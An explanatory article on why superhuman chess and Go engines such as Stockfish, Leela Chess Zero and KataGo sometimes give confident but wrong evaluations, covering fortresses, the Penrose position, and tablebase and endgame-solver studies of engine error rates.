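# Confident errors of superhuman chess and Go engines in rare positions

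## What does a chess or Go engine's evaluation measure?

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position, chooses a move and reports a number, called the evaluation, for how the two sides stand. Players prepare openings with the evaluation and broadcasters show it next to the board. This is reasonable, since the developers of the chess engine Stockfish describe it as stronger than any human even on old hardware. In most positions the evaluation is far better than human judgement, but in a few it is badly wrong and close to certain at the same time. For example, chess engines score some fortresses as wins. A fortress is a drawn position where the stronger side has a large material advantage but no way to break through. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, rates certain ring-shaped groups of its own stones as safe until just before the opponent captures them.

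The true value of a position is the result if both sides play perfectly. An evaluation is a confident misevaluation if it is close to a certain win or loss but contradicts the true value. Engines compute true values only in simple positions, and an evaluation that is wrong about perfect play may still be a good forecast of something else. What the evaluation forecasts depends on how the engine learned, how it searches and what scale it uses to report evaluations.

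### The rules of Go, briefly

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is.

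An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone that fills one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other stays open. Often two opposing groups are adjacent and neither has two eyes, so they are in a capturing race, in which each player fills the other's liberties one at a time. In the simplest kind, with no eyes and no shared liberties, the player to move wins if their group has at least as many liberties as the enemy group. Miscounting by one liberty can therefore reverse the result of the race, which decides the game when the groups are big.

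When one stone captures another, the opponent could sometimes restore the earlier position by capturing straight back. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture, so the opponent must play elsewhere first. Superko extends the rule to forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, uses a scoring system in which a player scores one for each point they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties.

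### How the network learns to evaluate

Most of today's engines descend in some way from DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero's single neural network, which has two outputs. The first, called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. The second, called the value network, gives a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end.

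The network starts with random weights and no knowledge beyond the rules. It then plays against itself, with a search (described below) choosing the moves for both sides. At the end the rules supply the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The program stores each position together with z and with π, the share of its effort that the search spent on each move. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

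l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a value far from the game's result. The second pulls the policy p towards the moves that the search ranked highest. The third keeps the weights small, which helps prevent the network from memorising the data. The updated network plays the next batch of games, and the loop repeats. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the training positions as coming from a rolling queue, in which new and slightly better games replace older ones. The training distribution consists of the positions this process produces and how often each occurs.

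The rules of the game supply true values to this loop only at the very end of a game. For every earlier position, the training target is the result of the engine's game against itself. This target is crude because, as Wu points out, an entire game yields only one noisy binary result. KataGo's main training run in that paper recorded about 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, so on average about 57 positions shared one label. If a player blundered near the end of a won game and lost, the won positions before the blunder went into training as losses.

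KataGo's value loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result, whereas AlphaZero's is the squared error. With natural logarithms, the loss for a 99% prediction is 0.01 nats if it comes true and about 4.6 if it proves wrong (KataGo multiplies both by 1.5 before adding the other terms). For AlphaZero, a 99% prediction with no draws corresponds to v = 0.98, and the losses are 0.0004 and 3.92. Both losses are smallest on average when the prediction matches the frequency of wins, so if one side wins 70% of the positions that the network cannot distinguish, the best output for all of them is 70%.

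A penalty of 4.6 nats strongly discourages false confidence in common positions, but its effect on training scales with how often the mistake arises. Suppose a kind of position appears once in a million samples and the network is 99% confident in the wrong result every time. The mistake adds less than five millionths of a nat to the average loss, whereas a single evenly balanced position has a loss of 0.69 nats. KataGo's run of 241 million samples would have included about 241 positions of this kind.

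Wu trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner, so that it would learn more from each game. A win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game. Comparing predicted ownership with the final board shows where the prediction was wrong.

### From the network's output to the number on the screen

A network can evaluate a position in one pass, without searching any continuations. KataGo's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, lists the resulting win rate as the raw win rate, separately from the win rate after search, which is the one users normally see.

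KataGo and AlphaZero both use Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly walks down a tree of possible moves from the current position. At each step it chooses a move using a formula that balances high policy probability, good values so far and few previous visits. When a walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the running average of every position along the path. The number of positions examined, called visits, is the usual measure of search effort. The engine usually plays the move with the most visits.

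The evaluation after search is an average of many network evaluations, mixed with exact results wherever the search reached the end of a game. If 90 of 100 visits went to positions rated 0.95 and the other 10 went to positions rated 0.20 that follow one strong reply by the opponent, the average is 0.875. That indicates a comfortable advantage, although a perfect opponent would always choose the strong reply. Further visits gradually lower the average, because at the opponent's turn the search favours moves that are bad for the engine. The policy network largely determines how soon the search first tries the strong reply.

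Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, a refinement of minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move and passes the resulting value back up the tree. In the example above, minimax would return 0.20 as soon as it had examined the awkward reply, with no averaging. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that provably cannot affect the answer. Stockfish adds many shortcuts that are only probably safe. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine discards over 90% of moves and so misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find at lower depth. In exchange, it examines a very large number of positions. In the 2017 matches it searched 70 million per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, according to Silver and colleagues, and Stockfish 18 exceeds 500 million on the best hardware.

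That speed needs a small network. Since version 12, Stockfish has used an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, a shallow four-layer design that runs on an ordinary processor in under a microsecond. The developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team trained on hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine built on the AlphaZero recipe. Although the two leading chess engines search in quite different ways, their evaluations are not independent, and a mistake in Leela's network can enter Stockfish's training data.

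### Pawns and probabilities

Chess engines traditionally reported evaluations in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) notes that equal steps on this scale don't affect the result equally. At an evaluation of 1, the worse side can usually still draw. At 2 it mostly loses, and going from 10 to 11 makes no difference to the result.

Stockfish's scores still look like pawn counts, but since version 15.1, released in December 2022, +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 a nearly certain draw. The developers fit this conversion to games Stockfish plays against itself and refit it as the engine changes. *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (Next Chess Move, 2026) records the latest refit, which used two million games. It rescaled the old 0.78 to 1.00 and put the chance of a draw at 0.00 at 98.7%, without changing how the engine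 plays. At the reference amount of material, the chance of winning rises from roughly 7.5% at +0.50 to more than 99% at +2.00. Anyone who still reads +2.00 as a two-pawn lead with some work left to do underestimates the chance of winning it represents.

Leela gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. A typical output is 395, 324 and 281 thousandths, which is an expected score of 0.56 if a draw counts as half a point. AlphaZero's single value gives only the expected score, which loses information because 0.50 can describe a dead draw or a wild position that either side may win. Two drawn games from the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship show the difference. In one, Stockfish displayed 0.00 from move 22 on, while Leela put the chance of a draw below one half until move 50. In the other, Leela's output indicated a draw almost from the start. Leela's developers later added a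 score that follows Stockfish's convention, to make the engines comparable (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). Even on this common scale, the two engines' probabilities refer to different games, because each engine has its own model of how play will continue.

### Three things an evaluation might estimate

An evaluation might estimate a position's true value, the expected result of self-play, or the expected result against a particular opponent. In easy positions, these are the same.

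Suppose, though, that White is pressing in a chess ending that Black can hold only by finding the one drawing move ten times in a row. The true value is a draw, or 0.50 for White. If an engine plays both sides and finds the drawing move 95% of the time at each turn, Black holds about 60% of the games (0.95 to the tenth power), and White's expected score is 0.70. A club player who finds each move 60% of the time holds about one game in 165, so White's expected score against that player is 0.997.

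All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Only the first depends on the position alone, and it can only be 0, 0.50 or 1. An evaluation of 0.70 therefore cannot be a true value. It expresses either uncertainty about which of those three values is correct or a forecast of play that includes mistakes. An evaluation of 0.99 is easier to misread because it is so close to 1 that it can be mistaken for a true value.

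The training target described above is the second quantity, and its two players have the same weaknesses because they are copies of the same engine. If a single surprising manoeuvre wins for Black but the policy gives it almost no probability, neither copy plays it, White wins as predicted, and training counts the prediction as correct. I would not call such a network badly calibrated at predicting self-play, but its evaluation of the position is still wrong.

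The third quantity matters whenever the opponent is not a copy of the engine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It won most of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. A forecast that assumes both sides play like KataGo is of little use against such an opponent. Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability, and measure it as how much more the best possible opponent gains against a player with a fixed strategy than it would if both sides played perfectly. Some engines let the user request the third quantity directly. Leela Chess Zero, for example, accepts both players' ratings and adjusts its win, draw and loss forecast accordingly.

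KataGo's author met the same problem with scores instead of win rates, and gave an example in the Go forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. One move leads to a safe, predictable loss by about 4 points. Another is complicated and gives slim winning chances, but loses by 20 points on average. An engine trained to win picks the complicated move, so its expected self-play score is −20, even though 4 extra points would make the game fair. KataGo now reports both the expected score and the number of points that would make the game fair, and its documentation recommends the second for most purposes.

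### How to show that a verdict is wrong

Tablebases list every chess position with up to seven pieces, along with its result under perfect play and the moves that achieve it. Sadmine, Husna and Müller used them in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* to count the engines' mistakes. Stockfish can consult tablebases during its search, and it prints a score near 200.00 when it finds a forced route to a position they list as won.

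Go has no equivalent for the full board, which allows about 10^172 positions. Exact solvers exist only for small boards and for endgames with a special structure. The solver in *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) marks the stones and territory that are already safe, splits the rest into independent local fights, analyses each, and combines the results to find a best move for the whole board. It can handle puzzles whose solutions run past 60 moves. On such a puzzle, an engine should give a winning move a win rate near 1 and a losing move a win rate near 0.

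Proof is sometimes possible in larger positions. In a chess fortress, an analyst can show that the defender has an adequate reply to each of the attacker's tries, however many pieces are on the board. In Go, an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 proves that certain groups are safe even if the opponent plays unlimited moves in a row. Such proofs cover only positions with enough structure, and a human proof can contain a gap, so it helps to check the critical lines by computer.

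The outcome of a game is weaker evidence. A 99% forecast should fail about once in a hundred games, so one upset proves little. Ten failures in ten independent games would be much stronger evidence, since the probability of that is 10^−20 if the forecasts are sound. Even that shows only that the engine misjudged its prospects against this opponent. To show an error about the true value, one must also show that, from the evaluated position, the loser had no defence that would have avoided the loss. This is sometimes easy in Go, for example when a large group has one liberty left and the opponent, who is next to move, can capture it.

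### Legal but off-distribution

The positions where these errors occur are legal, and most do not look absurd. Their novelty does not explain the errors either. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked had learned from about 57 million self-play games, a tiny fraction of all possible games. Almost every middlegame position is therefore new to the network, yet it evaluates most of them very well because the features that decide them (liberties, eyes, the borders of territory) occur in other arrangements in millions of training positions.

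A position is off-distribution when its decisive feature almost never occurs in training. For example, White can legally have four knights, but only by promoting two pawns to knights. A queen is nearly always the better choice, so self-play hardly ever produces such a position. If the result depends on how the four knights work together, the network has had almost no relevant examples to learn from. More generally, the engine generates its training data by playing against a copy of itself, so the data lacks positions that both copies avoid.

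Developers counter this by adding randomness. In the searches that generate KataGo's training data, random noise supplies a quarter of the weight in the initial probabilities for the next move, so that unexpected moves get tried. This helps with a single surprising move, but a structure that takes twenty or thirty unusual moves to build while the opponent leaves it alone remains very unlikely to appear by chance.

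## Why do chess engines see a win in a drawn fortress?

In a fortress, the attacker has much more material but never breaks in, and can keep making safe moves until a rule of the game ends play. Most draws in chess instead come from an event, such as stalemate, perpetual check or the exchange of the last pawns.

### A small fortress, move by move

The Leela Chess Zero blog post *Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018) collects fortresses as a challenge to engines. In one of them, White gives up a bishop to reach the position below, with Black to move. Capital letters are white pieces and lowercase letters are black pieces (K is a king, R a rook, P a pawn).

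```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . k . . r
6  . . p . . . . .
5  . p P p . . . .
4  . . . P . . . .
3  P P . . . P P .
2  . . . P . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has a rook and four pawns against seven pawns. On the usual count (five for a rook, one for a pawn), Black is two points ahead, and a rook that gets behind enemy pawns normally wins several of them. To make progress, Black has to bring in the king or the rook, or open a new line with a pawn.

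The black king would have to cross the fourth row. Pawns capture one square diagonally forward, so the white pawns on a3 and b3 guard a4, b4 and c4, and those on f3 and g3 guard e4, f4, g4 and h4. A white pawn occupies d4, and the king cannot get next to it to capture it.

The rook has two open columns, e and h. A white king on g2 guards h1, h2 and h3. If the rook goes to e8 to enter on e2, the king steps to f2, where it guards e1, e2 and e3. When the rook returns to the h-column, the king steps back to g2, so it can always guard the rook's entry squares in one move.

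That leaves the pawns on a7 and b5, since the other two cannot move. In the blog's main line, Black moves the king to f5 and tries the rook on the h-column and then the e-column, but the white king steps across in time to meet it. Black then advances the a-pawn to a5 and puts the rook behind it on a8. If Black pushes the b-pawn to b4, White must not capture, because the recapture would open the a-column for the rook. White moves the a-pawn to a4 instead, and the pawns lock. If Black instead pushes the a-pawn to a4, White locks the pawns by moving the b-pawn to b4. Either way, Black has no pawn moves left, and White moves the king back and forth.

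This argument covers an unlimited number of continuations in a few sentences because it is about squares rather than sequences of moves. An engine's search doesn't include this kind of reasoning.

### Stockfish against Leela, April 2025

A fortress with far more pieces arose on 8 April 2025 in a game between Stockfish, playing White, and Leela Chess Zero (Classical Cup 4, match 11, game 15). After Stockfish moved a knight to f5 on move 47, White had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, and was about to win another pawn. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), Stockfish evaluated the position as essentially a certain win.

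Leela replied 47...Qxf5, giving up its queen for the knight. After 48 exf5 White had a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop, a knight and an extra pawn, a seven-point material lead. But locked pawns closed the four left-hand columns, and White's own pawns on f5 and h5 blocked two more. The queen and rooks could get in only by capturing on e5 or g5, and Black guarded both squares several times.

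Jouni Uski posted the full game score on the computer-chess forum TalkChess (Uski, in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*). It shows 34 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish then gave up both rooks for a rook and a pawn and pushed its f-pawn to f7. The queen still could not break into the fortress, and the game was adjudicated a draw after move 132.

Peter Martan, a forum user, noted that Stockfish took quite a while to show a drawing evaluation during the game. He and others later analysed the position at home. All the evaluations here come after search and are from White's point of view:

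| Engine | Position | Search | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | after 47 Nf5 | about 5 minutes | +3.12 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | before move 81 | 2.4 billion positions | +1.03 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | after 47 Nf5, with the later analysis in memory | 8.9 billion positions | +1.99 |
| Leela 0.31.2 | after 47 Nf5 | 11 to 12 million positions | +1.02 |
| Crystal (a modified Stockfish) | after 47 Nf5 | 113 billion positions | +0.11 |

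On Stockfish's scale, +3.12 means an almost certain win. Even after more than thirty moves of shuffling, its evaluation was +1.03, which gives White roughly a 50% chance of winning.

Leela did not score the position as a dead draw either. An older version, 0.31.0, immediately gave +0.85 for the queen sacrifice and +8.27 for Black's next-best move, so it could choose the sacrifice simply because the alternatives scored much worse. In version 0.31.2, the score for the sacrifice began between +1.18 and +1.40, fell to +0.88 within seconds and was back at +1.02 after ten minutes of search. Crystal's result and 85 moves of failed attempts are good evidence, but not proof, that the position after 47...Qxf5 is a draw.

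### Why a longer search returns the same score

In self-play, the side with an extra rook or queen nearly always wins. A network trained to predict results therefore learns to evaluate that side as far ahead. Positions where the extra piece can't break through are too rare in training to change that evaluation much.

Search does not correct the network's error here, because it can only pass back the values of the positions it reaches. Suppose the network gives +3 to every position inside the fortress. Minimax then returns +3 whichever quiet moves the two sides choose, whether the search depth is 10, 30 or 60. It discards lines in which White throws away material, because they score lower for White, and lines in which Black opens the position, because they score higher for White. Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem, because the average of many values near +3 is also near +3.

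A search can prove a win by finding one plan that works against every defence, but to prove a fortress it must rule out every winning plan, of any length. No finite line of moves can show that no such plan exists, so the search can't distinguish a fortress from a position where the win is slightly deeper than it has searched.

A position that occurs three times is a draw, and engines score repetitions as draws during the search. This helps them recognize a fortress only when the attacker has few possible arrangements, because an attacker with several mobile pieces can produce new ones for a very long time.

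### The fifty-move rule

Either player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or pawn move, a total of 100 half-moves. Just after a capture, this draw is too far ahead for almost any line in the search to reach. The Leela Chess Zero blog post estimated that traditional engines would have to look 80 or more half-moves ahead to solve fortresses. After each side has made 35 such moves, the draw is only 30 half-moves away. The lines in which White shuffles its pieces now end in a draw, so the evaluation falls towards 0.00 although nothing important on the board has changed.

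In the April 2025 game, Stockfish began giving up its rooks 31 half-moves before the fifty-move rule would have made the game a draw. The captures restarted the count, as did the pawn moves that followed. An engine that overrates its position will choose such a sacrifice if it scores the resulting position at +2 and shuffling at 0.00.

An engine that wrongly evaluates a fortress as a win can lose the game by avoiding a draw. Sam Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* describes a three-minute internet game between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and the engine Rybka. Nakamura locked the position and twice gave up a rook for a lesser piece, leaving Rybka with extra material that it could not use. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka gave up a pawn to avoid it, and Nakamura won.

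Restarting the count can also prolong a wrong evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports another fortress that Leela built against Stockfish, in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves.

### The Penrose position

The best-known example is a position that nobody would reach in a normal game. The newly founded Penrose Institute, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, published it in March 2017. White has a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The institute hoped that human solutions would help explain consciousness. Penrose explained the engines' failure by saying that a computer "just assumes a black win because of the number of pieces" (quoted in Crew, 2017).

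The draw is easy to prove. Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns block one another in a corner, so only the bishops can move. All three are on dark squares, while White's king and four pawns are on light ones. White can keep the king on light squares by moving it diagonally, and the bishops can never attack it there or take away its next move. White only has to avoid moving the pawns, because capturing a rook with one would free Black's queen.

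Black's material lead is 29 points, and the engines of 2017 reported roughly that score. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives 31.72 pawns for Fritz 13 and 24.91 for Houdini 5. In zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Dann Corbit posted a log in which one engine's score stayed at 27.98 pawns for Black at every depth from 17 to 63, while the number of positions searched grew from 156,000 to 592 million. The minimax argument predicts this constant score. Komodo 10's score even rose, from 28.16 at depth 9 to 33.12 at depth 46, probably because small differences between bishop arrangements add up when the search can choose among more of them.

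ChessBase also found that Fritz 13 reported the draw within seconds once two of the bishops were gone, but not in any reasonable time with only one gone. A single bishop can occupy at most 32 dark squares, so the search soon runs into repetitions, whereas three bishops have up to 4,960 arrangements. A modified Stockfish called pedantFish evaluated the position with all three as 0.00 after its user had stepped back and forth through the moves to store results from later positions in memory (*Penrose Puzzle*).

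Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test in *Diversifying AI* (2023), retraining AlphaZero and giving it the same position. Before any search, the value network predicted a win for White, who had only a king and four pawns. After search, the evaluation changed to a loss for White. A network that had learned only to count material would have favoured Black, so the first prediction suggests that the network's output on a position this strange was close to arbitrary.

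One reason not to draw broad conclusions from the Penrose position is that it requires two black pawns to have become bishops on the same colour as the original one, which hardly ever makes sense. The fortresses from the two engine matches are more troubling, because their pieces and pawn chains are ordinary and only the lack of an entry point is unusual. The chess columnist Devangshu Datta also notes that engines often misjudge fortresses in practical play (Datta, in *CHESS#1244*). However, published examples are selected failures, so they don't show how often engines err in ordinary endings, which tablebases can measure.

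### Handwritten rules, NNUE and larger networks

Handwritten evaluations added up points for factors such as material, piece activity and king safety. A programmer could add a rule for one known fortress, but each new type needed another rule. NNUE replaced such rules, though *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes Stockfish's evaluation as fast and less precise, and Leela's as slow but very strong.

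Zahavy and colleagues compared several engines on 53 positions, made up of Penrose's positions, fortresses from a book on endgames, blocked positions of their own, and variations on these. An engine got a position right if its evaluation after search was close to the true value. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8, which used a handwritten evaluation, got 32% right, and Crystal got 58%. Stockfish 15, which used NNUE, got 57% with 20 minutes per position and 42% with two. The retrained AlphaZero got 45% with search time comparable to the 20-minute runs.

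Stockfish's search also improved between the two versions, so the network accounts for only part of the rise from 32% to 57%. AlphaZero's middling result shows that a large network trained by self-play does not solve the problem by itself. The Leela project acknowledged in a 2018 post that its early network did no better in fortresses than traditional engines.

Later Leela networks do better in at least some cases. Monroe and Chalmers tested their own network, which has 243 million parameters and learned from Leela's self-play games, on the fortress that Stockfish scored at +7. Without search, its output was a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance that the defender loses. It also assigned 92.8% of its move probability to the only move that draws. The network is a transformer, so every square can exchange information with every other square in a single step. That may help, because whether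 an attacker can get in depends on the whole board. However, the network's developers chose to show this example, and 21.5% is still high for a drawn position.

Leela has progressed slowly since then. According to a project update that Lothar Jung reposted in April 2026, attempts to improve its BT4 network with further self-play only restored the network's previous strength (Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*). Stockfish may gain more, because version 19 learned from positions that a Leela network had rescored. Leela's lower scores for fortresses could have carried over if Stockfish's much smaller network can represent them, but whether they did is still unknown.

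### Does it matter, if the engine still wins?

Many people in computer chess reply that engines exist to win games, and that a wrong score doesn't matter if the moves are good. In zenpawn's thread, the chess programmer H. G. Muller wrote that developers build engines to beat other engines, not to understand chess. Corbit added that every strong engine would draw the Penrose position despite giving it an absurd score.

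An engine chooses a move by comparing scores, so an error that affects every move equally does not change its choice. White has four legal king moves in the Penrose position, and all of them draw. *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) describes a 1979 game in which the program CHESS 4.8 had a pawn against David Levy's queen. The program scored its position as lost but defended perfectly to a draw.

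Programmers also have little incentive to fix the problem. If an engine loses half a point to a fortress once in 200 games, it loses an average of 0.0025 points per game, which is worth less than two Elo points between equal opponents. A fortress detector that slowed down the evaluation of all other positions could easily lower the engine's rating by more than that. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on IBM's Deep Blue, suggested to Friedel that programmers either have no interest in something so unlikely or are lazy.

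This explains why the error has survived for decades, but the explanation holds only if the error is the same for every move. It isn't when only some moves lead into a fortress. Friedel gives a study in which White, already far behind, can draw only by giving up both bishops to gain time to build an unbroken diagonal wall of eight pawns. White is then 13 points behind in material but safe. Engines scored White as about eight pawns behind at the start, kept the bishops and lost. To choose the right move, an engine has to know that the final position is a draw.

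The attacker can make the opposite mistake and head for a fortress because it looks like a win. Monroe and Chalmers say that Leela's position in the Computer Chess Championship game was lost before it built the fortress, so Stockfish's error there lost it half a point. It is less clear whether an error lost half a point in the April 2025 game, because nobody has shown that a different 47th move would have won. The Spectator points out that Stockfish won that match anyway, which fits the view that such errors matter little over many games.

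The defence is much weaker when a person uses the engine to analyse. Someone who sees −3 next to every move may resign a drawn game, and someone who sees +3 may give up a real advantage for a position that cannot be won. Either decision is just as harmful even if the engine wins thousands of other games. Engine advice has misled players at the highest level. Copeland recalls that Vladimir Kramnik prepared a line against Peter Leko in which the engine at first showed Kramnik winning. Leko had let his engine run for longer, found the refutation and won the game. The position involved a mating attack rather than a fortress, but Kramnik's mistake was to rely on the engine's evaluation.

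In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai was in a difficult position against Arshak Petrosian and offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian took it, the pawns locked, and his queen never got out to attack anything. According to The Spectator, later analysis shows that Petrosian, who was White, could have won by delaying the capture. Copeland notes that an engine would also take the queen, so a player who followed its advice would turn a win into a draw while the evaluation still showed a win.

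## How often are engines confidently wrong when the right answer is known?

Published fortresses can't show how often engines err, because they were selected as examples of engine failure. Measuring an error rate requires a large set of positions whose true values are known and that nobody picked for their difficulty. Chess tablebases provide this for endgames with few pieces, and exact solvers provide something similar for small games and parts of Go.

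Most of the studies count wrong moves, which measures wrong evaluations only indirectly. An engine may play perfectly in a fortress while its evaluation is badly wrong, and in a close position it may choose a losing move that it rated at only 55%.

### Leela Chess Zero in endings with three to five pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They kept every position where the choice of move could affect the result, about 20.7 million. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was still correct.

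They first let the policy network choose alone, by playing the move with the highest probability, and then added a search of 400 visits. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis with the same title, also tried longer searches and a random 1% sample of a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. These are the shares of positions in which Leela made a mistake:

| Ending | Positions | Policy alone | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
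|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | 0.009% | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20.6 million | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces (one type) | 830,716 | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.028% |

A network from early in the same training run made far more errors, choosing wrongly in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and 0.8% with search. The jump in errors from four pieces to five is partly because Haque chose a five-piece ending that is hard for humans.

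In some endings, the policy network erred more often in drawn positions than in won ones. With queen against rook, the queen's side usually wins, and only about 3.4% of the tested positions are draws. The network erred in 2.0% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. In the five-piece ending, the rates were 5.2% for draws and 1.1% for wins. Like fortresses, these draws are exceptions in a type of position that one side normally wins. In several other four-piece endings, however, Leela erred more often in won positions.

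Haque also grouped positions by how many half-moves away the mate was. Without search, the error rate was highest at the distances with the fewest positions, even when the mate was close. This fits the idea that networks do badly on positions that are rare in their training, but Haque did not count how often these positions came up in Leela's training. The policy network immediately chose a winning move in the longest win of the five-piece ending, 131 half-moves from mate, so distance alone was not an obstacle.

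### What the mistakes look like

In the most common kind of mistake, the policy network ranks a wrong move above the right one and the search corrects it. In one queen ending from the thesis, the policy network gives the winning move a probability of 9.7% and a drawing move 10.7%. The value network rates the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. The search therefore switches to the winning move after a few visits.

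Mistakes last longer when the value network is wrong too. In one four-piece position, White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black's rook is giving check. Two king moves win and a third only draws. The value network gave the drawing move 0.91, an expected score of about 96%, and rated both winning moves lower. The search needed about 12,000 visits to settle on a winning move.

Sometimes the policy network favors the right move but the search chooses a wrong one. In a pawn race that White wins by advancing, the value network scored the advance at 0.11 and a king move that only draws at 0.15. The search preferred the king move until it reached lines where both pawns had promoted, which the network scored above 0.99. From 2,700 visits on, the search chose the advance. In one five-piece position, the search was right for its first 36 visits and then wrong until visit 80,187.

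### Stockfish and Leela side by side

Sadmine and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 and a newer version of Leela on 17 types of ending, using a 1% sample of the five-piece ones. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish has no policy network, so its figures presumably come from its evaluation with next to no look-ahead. Both engines erred most often in drawn positions with queen against rook, at rates of 9.6% for Stockfish and 4.6% for Leela. In the three endings where it was tried, a search of 400 positions removed most of the mistakes.

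Some of the errors look strange to a human player. When White is winning with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, the simplest plan is often to capture the pawn. Yet White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Leela missed the win in 1.57% of winning queen-against-queen positions here, but in only 0.30% in the earlier study. The two studies used different networks, and Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below full strength.

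Both studies are now dated, and published counts of this kind appear to stop with the engines of 2023. More recent tests measure how much the remaining mistakes affect game results. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) reports a 50,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish 17.1, only one of which could consult six-piece tablebases. The copy without them scored 49.82%, which is only slightly further below 50% than chance would often produce. In another test Uski posted, tablebases added 1.77 Elo points over 38,184 games. A full-strength engine with time to search therefore loses very little from its errors in endings with few pieces.

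Exact answers are now available for more positions than these studies covered. The chess site Lichess has added a partial eight-piece tablebase, which covers about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice.

### Checking the evaluation itself

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined Leela's value network on chess puzzles with known solutions. The average win probability for the side to move was 63.0% in puzzles that the policy network solved and 21.6% in a group where it missed the win. The two networks share most of their layers, which probably helps explain why they tend to miss the same wins. The error usually disappeared one move later, with the value network preferring the position after the solution in 97.0% of the missed puzzles. The 21.6% average doesn't show how many individual evaluations were close to zero.

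The best evidence on how often confident misevaluations occur comes from tic-tac-toe, a much simpler game than chess or Go. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it played optimally with search. They compared the value network's output with the true value of every legal position, using the squared difference as the error. Values range from −1 to 1, so an error above 1 means the network favours the losing player. An error above 3 means it rates a won position below −0.73, or a lost one above 0.73.

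About 4% of all legal positions had an error above 3. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited, and they almost vanished in a version that started its training games from random positions. In many cases the policy network picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss, so optimal play hid the value network's errors. The experiment shows that perfect results in games do not guarantee accurate evaluations, but the network was tiny, so the 4% figure cannot be assumed to apply to Stockfish or KataGo.

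### Go endgames and life-and-death problems

Husna and Müller compared KataGo with an exact solver on Go endgame puzzles. The hardest set has 22 problems, all of which White wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's stronger network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. On 126 positions from perfectly played games, the rates were 94% and 98%. These positions often have several winning moves. KataGo played out 120 such positions as White against the solver and kept the win in 109.

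KataGo failed on one of the 22 problems even after 200,000 visits. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's estimated win rate on that problem was 30–34%, when the true value is 100%. The error is large but not confident, because a user who sees 32% knows that a win is still possible.

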